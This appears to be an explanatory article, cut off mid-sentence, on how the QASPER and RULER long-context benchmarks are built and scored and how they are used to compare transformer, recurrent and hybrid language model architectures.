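# Long-context question-answering benchmarks and the comparison of language model architectures

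## Why are long documents used to compare model architectures?

A long-context benchmark tests whether a language model can find information in a long text, such as the answer to a question or a number hidden among unrelated sentences. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how much text a model can use and to compare architectures, the ways computations are arranged inside a model. Transformers, the dominant architecture, keep a record of all the text they have read, which grows with the length of the text. Recurrent models keep a summary of fixed size, so they need less computation on long inputs, but the summary may lose information. Two benchmarks often used to study this loss are QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and RULER, which generates artificial tasks of any length.

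Models process text in tokens, which may be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of four characters or three-quarters of a word per token in English, so 4,096 tokens are about 3,000 words. The context length of an input is its length in tokens. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in one request, and its training length is the length of the longest input used to train it.

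### How a transformer reads

Self-attention is the part of a transformer that lets tokens affect one another. In each self-attention layer, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at position $t$, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $t$, which gives a similarity score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

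$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_s$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. A layer usually runs several of these computations in parallel, each with its own queries, and each one is called a "head".

Each attention head compares every token with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. An input of 4,096 tokens takes about 8.4 million comparisons per head. One of 32,768 tokens is eight times as long and takes about 537 million, or 64 times as many.

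Long documents also take more memory to process. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The keys and values of those earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows by the same amount with every token, and the processor must load all of it at each step. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) describes this loading as a severe bottleneck in running a transformer.

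### How a recurrent model reads

A recurrent model stores what it has read in a state, a block of numbers whose size the designer fixes in advance, and updates that state with each token. Anything it later produces about the earlier text must come from the state. The computation and memory needed per token stay constant, however long the input. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) treats the trade-off between attention and recurrence as one of compression: attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress the context, while a recurrent model is efficient but only as good as its compression.

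The two designs are closer than this makes them sound. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed that attention becomes a recurrence once the softmax is gone. If the weight on token $s$ is just the product $q_t^\top k_s$, the sum can be regrouped:

$$\sum_{s\le t}(q_t^\top k_s)\,v_s=\Big(\sum_{s\le t}v_s k_s^\top\Big)q_t=S_t\,q_t$$

Because the matrix $S_t$ does not depend on the query, the model can build it while reading, adding $v_t k_t^\top$ for each new token and then discarding the key and value. This method is called linear attention. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, $S_t$ holds 16,384 numbers whether the model has read ten tokens or a million. The published version also passes queries and keys through a simple function that keeps the weights positive, and divides by the sum of the weights. Softmax attention does not allow the regrouping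 because no finite matrix can exactly reproduce the exponential of the query-key dot product.

State-space models arrive at a similar design from control theory, which describes a system by a hidden state that changes with its inputs. In language models, the state follows $h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t$ and the output is $y_t=Ch_t$, where $x_t$ is the current input. Early versions applied the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step, so they could not keep or ignore a token based on its content. Mamba's main change was to compute some of these parameters from the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced its successor, Mamba-2, which reduces $A$ to a single number between 0 and 1 per head and step. Multiplying the old state by this number before adding the new token gives a form of linear attention in which the influence of earlier tokens fades.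 The change makes the model slightly less expressive, but its core layer runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's, which makes much larger states practical.

A hybrid model mixes recurrent or linear-attention layers with some layers of ordinary attention. The few attention layers are meant to supply exact lookup while the rest keep computation down. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* that many recent language models are hybrids.

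### Cache against state in numbers

How small a fixed-size state is depends on the model. One example comes from *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, a study led from NVIDIA, in which Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 model of about 8 billion parameters each.

The transformer has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head has a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. Each token therefore adds 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers to the cache in each layer, or 8,192 × 32 = 262,144 numbers across all layers.

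The Mamba-2 model has 56 layers. Each widens its input from 4,096 to 8,192 channels and keeps 128 numbers of state per channel, so a layer's state has 8,192 × 128, or about 1.05 million, numbers. The 56 layers together hold about 58.7 million. (A short convolution in each layer needs a small buffer as well, which hardly affects the total.)

The second figure divided by the first is 224, so after 224 tokens, or roughly 170 English words, the transformer has stored as many numbers as the Mamba-2 model ever will. At 4,096 tokens, the training length of both models, the transformer has stored 18 times as many.

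The figure of 224 tokens is for a transformer whose cache grows faster than in most current designs. Grouped-query attention slows this growth by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) gives the cache per layer as $2THd$ numbers for multi-head attention and $2TGd$ for grouped-query attention, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $H$ the number of query heads, $G$ the number of groups and $d$ the head width. With 8 groups in place of 32 heads, NVIDIA's transformer would store 65,536 numbers per token, and the Mamba-2 state would match the cache of 896 tokens. Grouping reduces quality very little. When Ainslie and colleagues converted a large multi-head model to 8 groups and trained it a little further, its average score over seven tasks went from 47.2 to 47.1, and the time per example fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds.

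NVIDIA's hybrid has only 4 attention layers, each with 8 groups, alongside 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 layers that do not mix tokens. Its cache grows by 8,192 numbers per token, 1/32 of the transformer's rate. The table compares the four designs in millions of stored numbers. The second column of figures is hypothetical, since NVIDIA's transformer used multi-head attention.

| Input length in tokens | Transformer, multi-head | Transformer, 8 groups | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
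|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 58.7 | 14.7 | 58.7 | 27.0 |
| 896 | 234.9 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 32.5 |
| 4,096 | 1,073.7 | 268.4 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| 32,768 | 8,589.9 | 2,147.5 | 58.7 | 293.6 |

This does not mean that Mamba-2 remembers 224 tokens, because identifying a token takes very few bits. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) notes that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits have room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. At that rate, 58.7 million such numbers could hold more than 100 million tokens. But a model has to learn to store text that densely and retrieve it, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that it will. The comparison does establish that the sizes of the two memories diverge very early and that the gap then widens with every token. Experiments are needed to measure how much a recurrent model actually loses.

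### What short tests and averages miss

On a question of a hundred tokens, the transformer above stores fewer numbers than Mamba-2 does. Short tests do not strain Mamba-2's fixed-size state, so they are unlikely to reveal differences in memory between the two models. Mamba-2 scored slightly higher on NVIDIA's twelve standard short tasks, averaging 54.7 against the transformer's 53.2. But Waleffe and colleagues also found that the same Mamba-2 model could not reliably retrieve a phone number from a list longer than about 1,000 tokens, while the transformer did so almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens.

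Researchers also compare models by how well they predict the next token, averaged over a large body of text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates to which the model narrows the next token, so lower is better. This average can hide a model's failure to retain information from much earlier in the text, because most tokens are predictable from grammar, general knowledge or the last few sentences.

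In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and several attention-free models on the same data and measured how much of the gap between them came from associative recall, which means returning the value that went with a given key earlier in the input. For example, if a text has already explained that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", a model that can look back can easily predict "worries" the second time. To find such tokens automatically, the team took the second word of any two-word sequence that had already occurred in the text and was rare in the training data. These made up 6.4% of all tokens and accounted for 82% of the average gap between the transformers and the attention-free models.

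For example, a small transformer and RWKV, a recurrent model, had similar overall perplexities in that study, at 11.0 and 11.6. The transformer did much better on the recall tokens, with a perplexity of 2.2 against 5.7. RWKV was marginally better on all other tokens, at 12.3 against 12.5.

Measuring average prediction error on longer texts does not by itself show whether a model uses long context. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) points out that Llama 2, a transformer with a window of 4,096 tokens, can predict a very long text well using only the 4,000 or so tokens before each one. Qiao and colleagues found the same problem when they compared six hybrids with a full-attention transformer. The curves of average prediction error on ordinary text were nearly identical. On a related measure that tracks long-context benchmarks closely,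 the designs differed widely after little training and became more similar after more.

A test that requires a fact from far back in the text can expose differences between architectures that perplexity hides. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models of similar size trained on the same collection of text. They tested both on questions about paragraphs of different lengths from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. Mamba had slightly lower perplexity, and the two answered about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. The sample was small, at 50 questions, but the result is in the direction one would expect, because a transformer's cache grows with the text and Mamba's state stays the same size.

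A recurrent model can in theory read an input of any length, but Huang (2024), in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, found that transformers, recurrent models and hybrids all lose accuracy steeply once the input exceeds their training length. A low score on a long input may therefore reflect a memory that is too small, or just an input longer than any the model was trained on.

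### Natural and synthetic tests

To get long inputs, testers either take documents that people wrote for other people and have humans ask questions about them, or have a program generate both the text and the answer.

QASPER is a natural test in this sense. In *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) collected questions from people who had read only a paper's title and abstract, and had others answer them from the full text. One reader asked which neural architecture a paper used as the base for its "attention conflict mechanisms". The reference answer, written in the answerer's own words, lists an encoder, an interaction block and a classifier.

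*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a synthetic benchmark. In its simplest task, the model must retrieve the number from a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", which is hidden in a long series of essays. The hidden sentence is called the needle, and the surrounding text is called the haystack.

A question about a real paper resembles what people want from a model, but the tester can't choose the paper's length. Waleffe and colleagues put the average QASPER input at about 4,900 tokens. This is about 22 times the length at which NVIDIA's transformer begins to store more numbers than Mamba-2, but much shorter than the windows of 128,000 tokens or more that models now offer. A model may also know the answer from its training, or guess it, without finding it in the text. Nobody needs a model to do a generated task such as finding magic numbers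 in essays, but the tester can change the length while keeping everything else the same, and the model can't rely on prior knowledge to produce a random number. Huang says researchers turned to synthetic tests because they needed this control, since it was unclear whether earlier long-document tests required the whole document.

The two kinds overlap. Hsieh and colleagues class several older benchmarks as mixtures of the two, and RULER itself includes two tasks that use human-written questions about real paragraphs. Its program places those paragraphs among others from the same collection.

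## What does QASPER ask, and how are its answers scored?

QASPER consists of 5,049 questions about 1,585 research papers on natural language processing. A model has to find the relevant passages in a paper, understand them and write a short answer. A program then scores the answer by counting the words it shares with answers people wrote. A model can lose points at any of these steps, so a low score does not by itself show that the model's memory is weak.

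### Questions, answers and evidence

Dasigi and colleagues collected about 18,000 openly available papers and recruited graduate students and freelancers who regularly read such papers. They paid by the hour, about $25 on average, because they wanted careful work more than many questions.

Twenty-five people wrote the questions, after searching the collection for topics that interested them. Unlike the question writers for many older reading tests, including SQuAD, they did not already know the answers. They had seen only a paper's title and abstract, so they could not borrow wording from the passage that contained the answer. This is probably one reason keyword search does poorly on their questions. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund ran a standard keyword method over passages from 1,508 of the papers at once, and its top result contained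 the right evidence for only 22.7% of the questions.

Another 51 people wrote the answers. For each question they first decided whether the paper answered it. If it did, they marked the smallest set of paragraphs, tables or figures that contained the answer, and then gave a concise answer. Many questions went to more than one person, and McDonald, Tsan and colleagues (2022), in *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend*, count 7,993 answers in all. There are four types:

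- Extractive answers (51.8%) copy one or more pieces of the paper's text.
- Abstractive answers (24.2%) are in the annotator's own words.
- Yes/no answers make up 13.9%.
- "Unanswerable" (10.2%) means that the annotator found no answer in the paper.

About 13% of the questions need a table or figure, which a text-only model can't process. Among answers whose evidence is all text, 55.5% draw on more than one paragraph. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found 43% when they counted questions instead of answers and left out those without usable evidence. A large share of the questions therefore require a model to combine several passages, although these may be close together. The evidence is spread fairly evenly over the sections of the papers.

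Some reference answers contain mistakes. When Dasigi and colleagues checked 273 answers to 100 questions, they judged 75.8% correct. One of the paper's example questions asks for "five dialogue attributes", but the reference answer lists six. However, 98 of the 100 questions had at least one correct answer, so the team made sure that nearly every question in the test set had several references.

### Answer F1

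QASPER takes its metric from SQuAD. The scoring program puts the model's answer and the reference into lower case, drops punctuation and articles such as "the", and counts the words they share. Precision, $P$, is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer. Recall, $R$, is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference. Answer F1 is their harmonic mean, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

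$$F_1=100\cdot\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the question is which datasets a paper uses, and the reference is "SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA". A model writes: "According to section four, the authors trained and evaluated a model on SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, using the official splits for each." Without its articles, this sentence has 20 words, four of which are in the reference. Recall is 4/4 = 1 and precision is 4/20 = 0.2, so the score is 100 × 0.4/1.2, or about 33. A model that answered just "SQuAD" would score higher despite leaving out three datasets, because a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4 give 40.

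If a question has several reference answers, the program compares the model's answer with each of them and keeps the highest score. A bad or unusually worded reference is therefore less likely to lower the model's score. But if one annotator wrote "yes" and another wrote "no", a model gets 100 for either answer.

To estimate how well people do, Dasigi and colleagues took test questions with at least three reference answers, scored each reference against the others and averaged the results, which gave 60.9. They call this a lower bound because each human answer had fewer references to match than a model's answer has, and because an expert researcher would probably have done better than their annotators. The human score was only 39.7 on abstractive answers, where two correct answers can share few words.

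### What the 2021 models scored

The main baseline was the Longformer-Encoder-Decoder (LED), a transformer that reduces computation by having most tokens attend only to nearby tokens. It accepts about 16,000 tokens, enough for 99% of the papers. The team fine-tuned it on QASPER's training questions, excluding those that need tables or figures. They fine-tuned other versions the same way, but gave them only part of the paper or none of it. The table gives answer F1 on the test set.

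| Input | Extractive | Abstractive | Yes/no | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.9 | 7.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 22.5 |
| Question and introduction | 6.6 | 3.2 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 24.1 |
| Question and full text | 31.0 | 15.8 | 70.3 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| Question and full text, with training to mark evidence | 30.0 | 15.0 | 68.9 | 45.0 | 33.6 |
| People (lower bound) | 58.9 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 60.9 |

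The model in the first row never saw a word of any paper, and it still got more than two-thirds of the score of the model that read everything. It could hardly answer the extractive and abstractive questions. Its points came from guessing "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". If one weights the four scores by how common each type is in the whole dataset, yes/no and unanswerable questions supply about 16 of 21 points. (The result is 21 and not 22.5 because the test set has a slightly different mix.)

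Full text raised the extractive score fivefold but lowered the unanswerable score from 66.7 to 26.2, probably because a model with no text loses little by answering "unanswerable" whenever a question does not call for yes or no, while a model with the paper can nearly always produce some phrase from it. The overall gain of 10 points therefore understates how much the paper helped. By the same weighting, extractive and abstractive answers added about 15 points, and unanswerable questions subtracted about 4. This complicates comparisons between models, because one that reads poorly can make up some of the difference by answering "unanswerable" more often.

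Training LED to mark the evidence as well had a similar effect. It raised the overall score slightly, but only because the model got better at unanswerable questions. Scores on the other three question types all fell a little. When McDonald and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions and retrained LED, the version that also learned to mark evidence scored 31.6, while the version trained only to answer scored 33.0.

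Dasigi and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence. When they gave LED only the paragraphs that the annotators had marked, its score rose from 32.8 to 45.0, closing 12 of the 28 points between LED and the human estimate. UnifiedQA, a transformer with better pretraining for question answering, could not process a full paper, but it scored 61.4 with the marked paragraphs. These scores are somewhat inflated because unanswerable questions have no marked paragraphs, which reveals that they are unanswerable.

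Both models in the experiment were transformers and neither had to search a long text, yet their scores differed by 16 points. A difference of that size between a transformer and a recurrent model on QASPER could therefore come entirely from general skill at answering questions. Even within one design, a model that is better at finding evidence can be worse at answering. A larger version of LED was better than the base version at picking out the right paragraphs, with an F1 of 39.4 against 29.9, but Dasigi and colleagues report that it was much worse at answering.

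### QASPER in other test suites

Most researchers now run QASPER as one task within a larger suite, and each suite has its own version.

*SCROLLS* (2022) is a collection of seven long-text datasets for models fine-tuned on each task. It leaves out 63 QASPER papers with fewer than 8,192 characters, along with their 176 questions. The input is the question followed by the paper, without instructions, because a fine-tuned model doesn't need them. LED scored 26.6 here, six points lower than in the original study, although it again had room for about 16,000 tokens. Among other differences in set-up, Dasigi and colleagues let every token of the question attend to the entire paper, while in SCROLLS only the first token of the input could do so. A standard transformer that saw only the first 1,024 tokens scored 26.3, almost the same as LED.

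*ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) adapted the data for general-purpose models that have not been trained on the task, using 500 questions. Each prompt starts with an instruction to answer with "a single phrase or sentence if possible", or with the word "unanswerable" if the article has no answer. The paper follows, and then the question. Moving the question to the end matters more for a recurrent model than for a transformer. A recurrent model that reads the question first can in principle select what to store, but if the question comes last, the model must already have stored the answer.

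*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) took 200 questions from QASPER's test set. It used nearly the same instruction but put it both before and after the paper's text, and limited answers to 128 tokens.

The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for running many benchmarks in a uniform way, has two *QASPER* tasks. Its README describes a multiple-choice task for yes/no questions and a text-generation task for free-form answers, which Dasigi and colleagues call abstractive. These two types make up 38% of the dataset's answers. The harness has no task for extractive answers, the largest group, or for unanswerable questions.

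| Version | Questions | Order of the input | If the paper is too long | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCROLLS | All but 176 | Question, paper | The suite's own baselines keep the beginning | Answer F1 |
| ZeroSCROLLS | 500 | Instruction, paper, question | Trim the paper and add a notice that text is missing | Answer F1 |
| LongBench | 200 | Instruction, paper, instruction, question | Cut out the middle | Answer F1 |
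| LM Evaluation Harness | Yes/no and free-form only | Not fixed by the README | Not fixed by the README | Multiple choice for yes/no, generated text for free-form |

The rules for handling long papers affect models with short windows the most. If the answer is in the middle of a paper, the input to a model with a 4,096-token window may include it in one suite but not in another.

Scores from different suites are not interchangeable, even when all are answer F1 scores. OpenAI's ChatGPT scored 49.3 in ZeroSCROLLS with a window of 4,096 tokens, while GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, a closely related model with four times the window, scored 43.3 in LongBench. The questions, the prompt and the model release also differed, so the lower score is not evidence that the larger window did harm. Estimates of human agreement vary too. Shaham and colleagues put it at 67.7 on their 500 questions, seven points above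 the original estimate.

Small samples add noise to the scores. The score for a single question lies between 0 and 100, so its standard deviation is at most 50, and the standard error of an average over 200 questions can be as large as 3.5 points. Some of this noise cancels when two models answer the same questions, since they tend to score low on the same ones, but it does not cancel between studies that use different questions.

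Recent papers often choose their own subset of QASPER. *Semantic Compression Trees* (2026) uses 173 answerable questions from the first 50 papers in the test set. *KVShareArena* (2026) uses 1,000 questions on 547 papers and reproduces LongBench's formatting procedure exactly, which allows a comparison with LongBench on a larger sample. A subset with only answerable questions does not reward a model for abstaining, so its scores can't be compared with scores on the full mix.

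### Human and model graders

In the ZeroSCROLLS results, Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 on QASPER by 56.9 to 50.7. This surprised Shaham and colleagues because GPT-4 had the best average over the whole suite. When they judged the answers to 100 of the questions by hand for correctness, ignoring their form, GPT-4 was ahead.

This was mostly because GPT-4 tended to write full sentences where the prompt asked for a phrase, which lowered its precision, as in the example with the four datasets. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, the team found that GPT-4 kept to the requested format in 71 of 200 answers and Anthropic's Claude in 191. Claude had the higher F1 there too, although GPT-4 was more often correct.

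So a model can lead by six points in answer F1 and still give fewer correct answers. A comparison of architectures can go wrong in the same way if one model has learned to write longer answers than the other. Training both on the same data reduces this risk but does not rule it out. Researchers can check for it fairly easily by reporting precision and recall separately, or the average answer length.

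A language model can also grade the answers, an option Bai and colleagues considered for LongBench. They acknowledged that F1 may underrate models that write at length, but they kept it because a model grader costs more to run and has its own biases.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces QASPER-MP, a new version of QASPER that uses a model grader. It places each paper among ten others from the dataset and adds a hint to the question, either the first author's surname or a few words of the title. With papers of average length, the input is roughly 50,000 tokens. The model being tested must answer the question and give the numbers of the lines that support its answer. The strictest score counts an answer only if both the answer and the line numbers are right. This addresses a weakness of the original test, because a model can easily guess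 "yes" but is unlikely to guess which lines in eleven papers support it.

Banerjee and colleagues ran proprietary models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on only 50 questions, which leaves a standard error of up to 7 points. They ran open-weight models on only 200. Their score is the percentage of answers that the grader accepts, which cannot be converted to or from answer F1.

### Contamination and recent scores

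QASPER's papers all date from 2020 or earlier, and their licences allow anyone to reuse them. Hugging Face's *QASPER* page offers the dataset under an open licence. A recent model may therefore have seen the papers during training, and perhaps the questions and answers too. SCROLLS keeps the reference answers to its test questions private, but this does little to keep them out of training data because the original test set is public.

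Asking the questions without the paper is one way to check for contamination. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 12.4 without the paper and 43.3 with it. For ChatGLM2-6B-32k, an open model, the scores were 14.2 and 31.5. Guessing can earn some points, and a program in ZeroSCROLLS that picked fixed replies or stretches of text at random scored 6.1. On HotpotQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 scored 31.7 without the text. This suggests that it had memorized a good deal of Wikipedia but little of QASPER.

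A raw score alone can be misleading. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 19.2 when given the paper and 12.5 without it, so about two-thirds of its score did not depend on reading the paper. Bai and colleagues suggest reporting the difference between the two scores, which is 6.7 points for this model.

The results from 2026 look similar, at least for small models. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) tested two models of about 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 scored 14.8 without the paper and 76.4 with it, and Qwen3 scored 15.7 and 70.1. The scores with the paper are above the human estimate of 60.9, but they do not show that these models read papers better than people do, because the test covers only answerable questions on 20 papers, and the questions appear to be new ones in the style of QASPER. On the 1,000 original questions in *KVShareArena*, an 8-billion-parameter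 model gained 32.6 points from having the paper, close to the 30.9 that GPT-3.5 gained in LongBench.

Low scores without the paper are good evidence that these models can't produce the answers from memory, but weaker evidence that they learned nothing useful from the papers in training. A model that can't produce a result from the question alone might still identify it quickly when given the surrounding text. Larger models may also have memorised more than the ones in these experiments.

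How memorisation distorts a comparison of architectures depends on the training data. Two models trained on the same text had the same opportunity to memorise the papers. Any answers both memorised will make their scores more alike and can hide a difference in how well they find answers in the supplied paper. If the models were trained on different text, one model's training data may have included more of QASPER, and its higher score could be mistaken for an advantage of its architecture.

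## What does RULER test, and how is its input built?

RULER's program generates 13 tasks. Eight require the model to find facts hidden in a long text, one to follow a chain of variables, two to identify frequent words, and two to answer reading-comprehension questions.

Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA began with 18 versions of the tasks. They tested eight open models on them and dropped near-duplicates, which they identified by correlated scores. They also favoured tasks that most models could already do at 4,000 tokens, to see whether good scores last as the input grows.

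### The eight needle tasks

Every needle is a sentence that links a key to a value, such as a word to a "special magic number". The prompt begins with a notice that such numbers are hidden in the text and that a quiz will follow. The long text comes next, and the question comes last. The model therefore has a description of the relevant sentences before it processes the text, but it gets the key to look up only afterward.

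| Task | Key and value | Rest of the text | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 1 | Word, number | A few filler sentences, repeated | One number |
| Single 2 | Word, number | Essays | One number |
| Single 3 | Word, identifier | Essays | One identifier |
| Multi-key 1 | Word, number | Essays and three other needles | One number |
| Multi-key 2 | Word, number | Other needles only | One number |
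| Multi-key 3 | Identifier, identifier | Other needles only | One identifier |
| Multi-value | Word, number | Essays | Four numbers that share a key |
| Multi-query | Word, number | Essays | Four numbers with different keys |

The numbers have seven digits. The identifiers are UUIDs, which are random strings of 32 hexadecimal digits. The essays are by the programmer and investor Paul Graham.

In each of the three single-needle tasks, the answer depends on only one sentence of the input. A recurrent model can pass at any length if it detects that sentence, stores one fact and discards everything else, so a high score on these tasks is weak evidence of a large memory.

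Multi-key 1 adds three distractors, which are sentences that resemble the target but have a different key. In multi-key 2 and 3, the whole text consists of needles, and their number grows with the input. Any needle could be the target, so a recurrent model must fit them all into its fixed-size state, while a transformer keeps them all in its cache. A seven-digit number contains about 23 bits of information and a random identifier up to 128. Multi-key 3 uses identifiers for both keys and values and should therefore require more state capacity than any other needle task.

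Longer values are also harder to reproduce. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, returns a seven-digit number correctly 93% of the time and a 32-digit identifier 72% of the time.

### Variable tracking

A reader of a news story has to work out that "the company", "the firm" and "it" are the same thing. Variable tracking is meant as a minimal version of this. The program gives one variable a number, sets a second variable equal to the first, a third equal to the second, and so on, and scatters these statements among filler sentences. RULER's standard setting is one chain with four hops, where a hop is one such copying step, so five variables end up with the same value. A very short input could look like this:

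> The grass is green. VAR KQD = 48213. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow. VAR MTB = KQD. Here we go. VAR RXF = MTB. There and back again. VAR LZP = RXF. The grass is green. VAR HWC = LZP. The sky is blue.
>
> Which variables have the value 48213?

A search for 48213 finds only KQD. A search for KQD then finds MTB, which leads to RXF, then LZP and finally HWC. The correct answer lists all five names. A longer input has the same five statements with more filler between them.

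RULER's standard variable-tracking task has only one chain, so every variable in the text belongs in the answer. A model can therefore get full marks by listing each name that follows "VAR" without tracing the chain. Adding a second chain would prevent this, and RULER has an option for it, but the 13 standard tasks do not use it.

### Counting words

In common-word extraction, the model is given a numbered list of words and must name the ten that appear most often. Ten words appear 30 times each, and every other word appears three times. To make the input longer, the program adds more uncommon words. A list of 3,000 entries contains 300 entries for the common words and 2,700 for 900 uncommon ones. A list of 30,000 entries still contains 300 for the common words, but has 29,700 for 9,900 uncommon ones, so the common words' share of the list falls from 10% to 1%.

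Frequent-word extraction uses made-up words and asks for the top three. Their frequencies follow a Zeta distribution, in which the word at rank $k$ appears about

$$n_k=\frac{k^{-\alpha}N}{\zeta(\alpha)}$$

times. Here $N$ is the total number of words, $\alpha$ controls how quickly the frequencies fall, and $\zeta(\alpha)=1+2^{-\alpha}+3^{-\alpha}+\dots$ makes the counts add up to $N$. RULER sets $\alpha$ to 2, and $\zeta(2)$ is about 1.645. For 10,000 words, the formula gives these counts:

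| Rank | Count | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,079 | Noise, which the prompt tells the model to ignore |
| 2 | 1,520 | Wanted |
| 3 | 675 | Wanted |
| 4 | 380 | Wanted |
| 5 | 243 | Not wanted |

The hardest part is telling rank 4 from rank 5. The ratio of their counts is $(5/4)^\alpha$, which is 1.56 when $\alpha$ is 2. If $\alpha$ were 1.5, the ratio would be 1.40 and the task would be harder. The ratio does not depend on $N$, so the wanted words stand out as clearly in a long input as in a short one. Frequent-word extraction differs in this way from common-word extraction, where the wanted words become rarer as the list grows.

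### Question answering

The human-written questions in the last two tasks come from SQuAD, where one paragraph contains the answer, and from HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts. The program lengthens the input by adding random paragraphs from the same dataset.

Unlike needle questions, which repeat the key exactly, questions about real paragraphs may use quite different words, so the model has to match by meaning. The two question-answering tasks are also the only ones in which a model can score points from what it learned in training, as GPT-3.5 did on HotpotQA in LongBench.

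### Scoring

Each prompt ends with the beginning of an answer, which the model only has to continue. In a needle task, this is a phrase such as "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is". Hsieh and colleagues added these openings to stop models from refusing or explaining. The scoring program checks whether the target string occurs in the model's output. The check ignores case, according to *Voltic* (2026), a study of recurrent memory that uses four of the needle tasks. When a task has several targets, the model gets credit for the share it returns.

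Extra words don't lower the score under this rule. The 20-word answer about datasets that got an answer F1 of 33 in the previous section would get 100 here if the four dataset names were the targets. RULER scores therefore depend much less than QASPER scores on whether a model tends to write short or long answers. However, a model can sometimes get full marks without identifying the right answer. In multi-key 1, for example, it could list all four numbers in the text.

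The original experiments tested each model on 39,000 examples, with 500 for each of the 13 tasks at each of six lengths: 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K, where K stands for 1,024 tokens. With 500 examples per task, the standard error is at most 2.2 points for one task and 0.6 for the average of all 13. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses 100 examples per task for its base model, which raises the maximum standard error of the average to 1.4 points. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists results for Qwen models with only 20 examples per task, which raises it to 3.1 points.

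The score for a given length is the plain average over the 13 tasks. Needle tasks make up 62% of that average, so a model can do badly at counting without lowering its score much. At 128K, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 77.0, with 92.6 on the needle tasks and 36.2 on the two word-counting tasks. Scores reported as RULER may not measure the same thing, because some studies leave out tasks. *Voltic*, for example, averages only its four needle tasks and states that the result is not the full RULER score.

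### Effective length and weighted averages

A language model may use a long input poorly even when the input is within the maximum length its maker advertises. To find a more realistic limit, Hsieh and colleagues defined effective length as the longest tested length at which a model's average score stays above a threshold. They set the threshold at 85.6, the score of the chat version of Llama 2 7B at 4K. For base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, they used the base version's score of 79.4.

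The threshold is a convention, and small score differences near it can change a model's effective length by a factor of two. Effective length also mixes how well a model does on short inputs with how much it loses on long ones. The 2024 results include clear examples of both problems.

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | Over 128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
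| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 32K | 95.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 32K | 93.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 |
| Mistral v0.2 7B | 32K | 16K | 93.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| LWM 7B | 1M | Under 4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 |

The smaller Llama 3.1 missed the threshold at 64K by 0.9 points, so its effective length is half that of the larger model, although it scored 10 points higher than the larger model at 128K. LWM, which was trained on inputs of up to a million tokens, never reached the threshold, but it lost only 17 points between 4K and 128K, while Mistral lost 80.

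For a finer ranking, Hsieh and colleagues also computed two weighted averages over the six lengths, one for users who mostly have long inputs and one for users who mostly have short ones. If $s_1$ is the score at 4K and $s_6$ the score at 128K, they are
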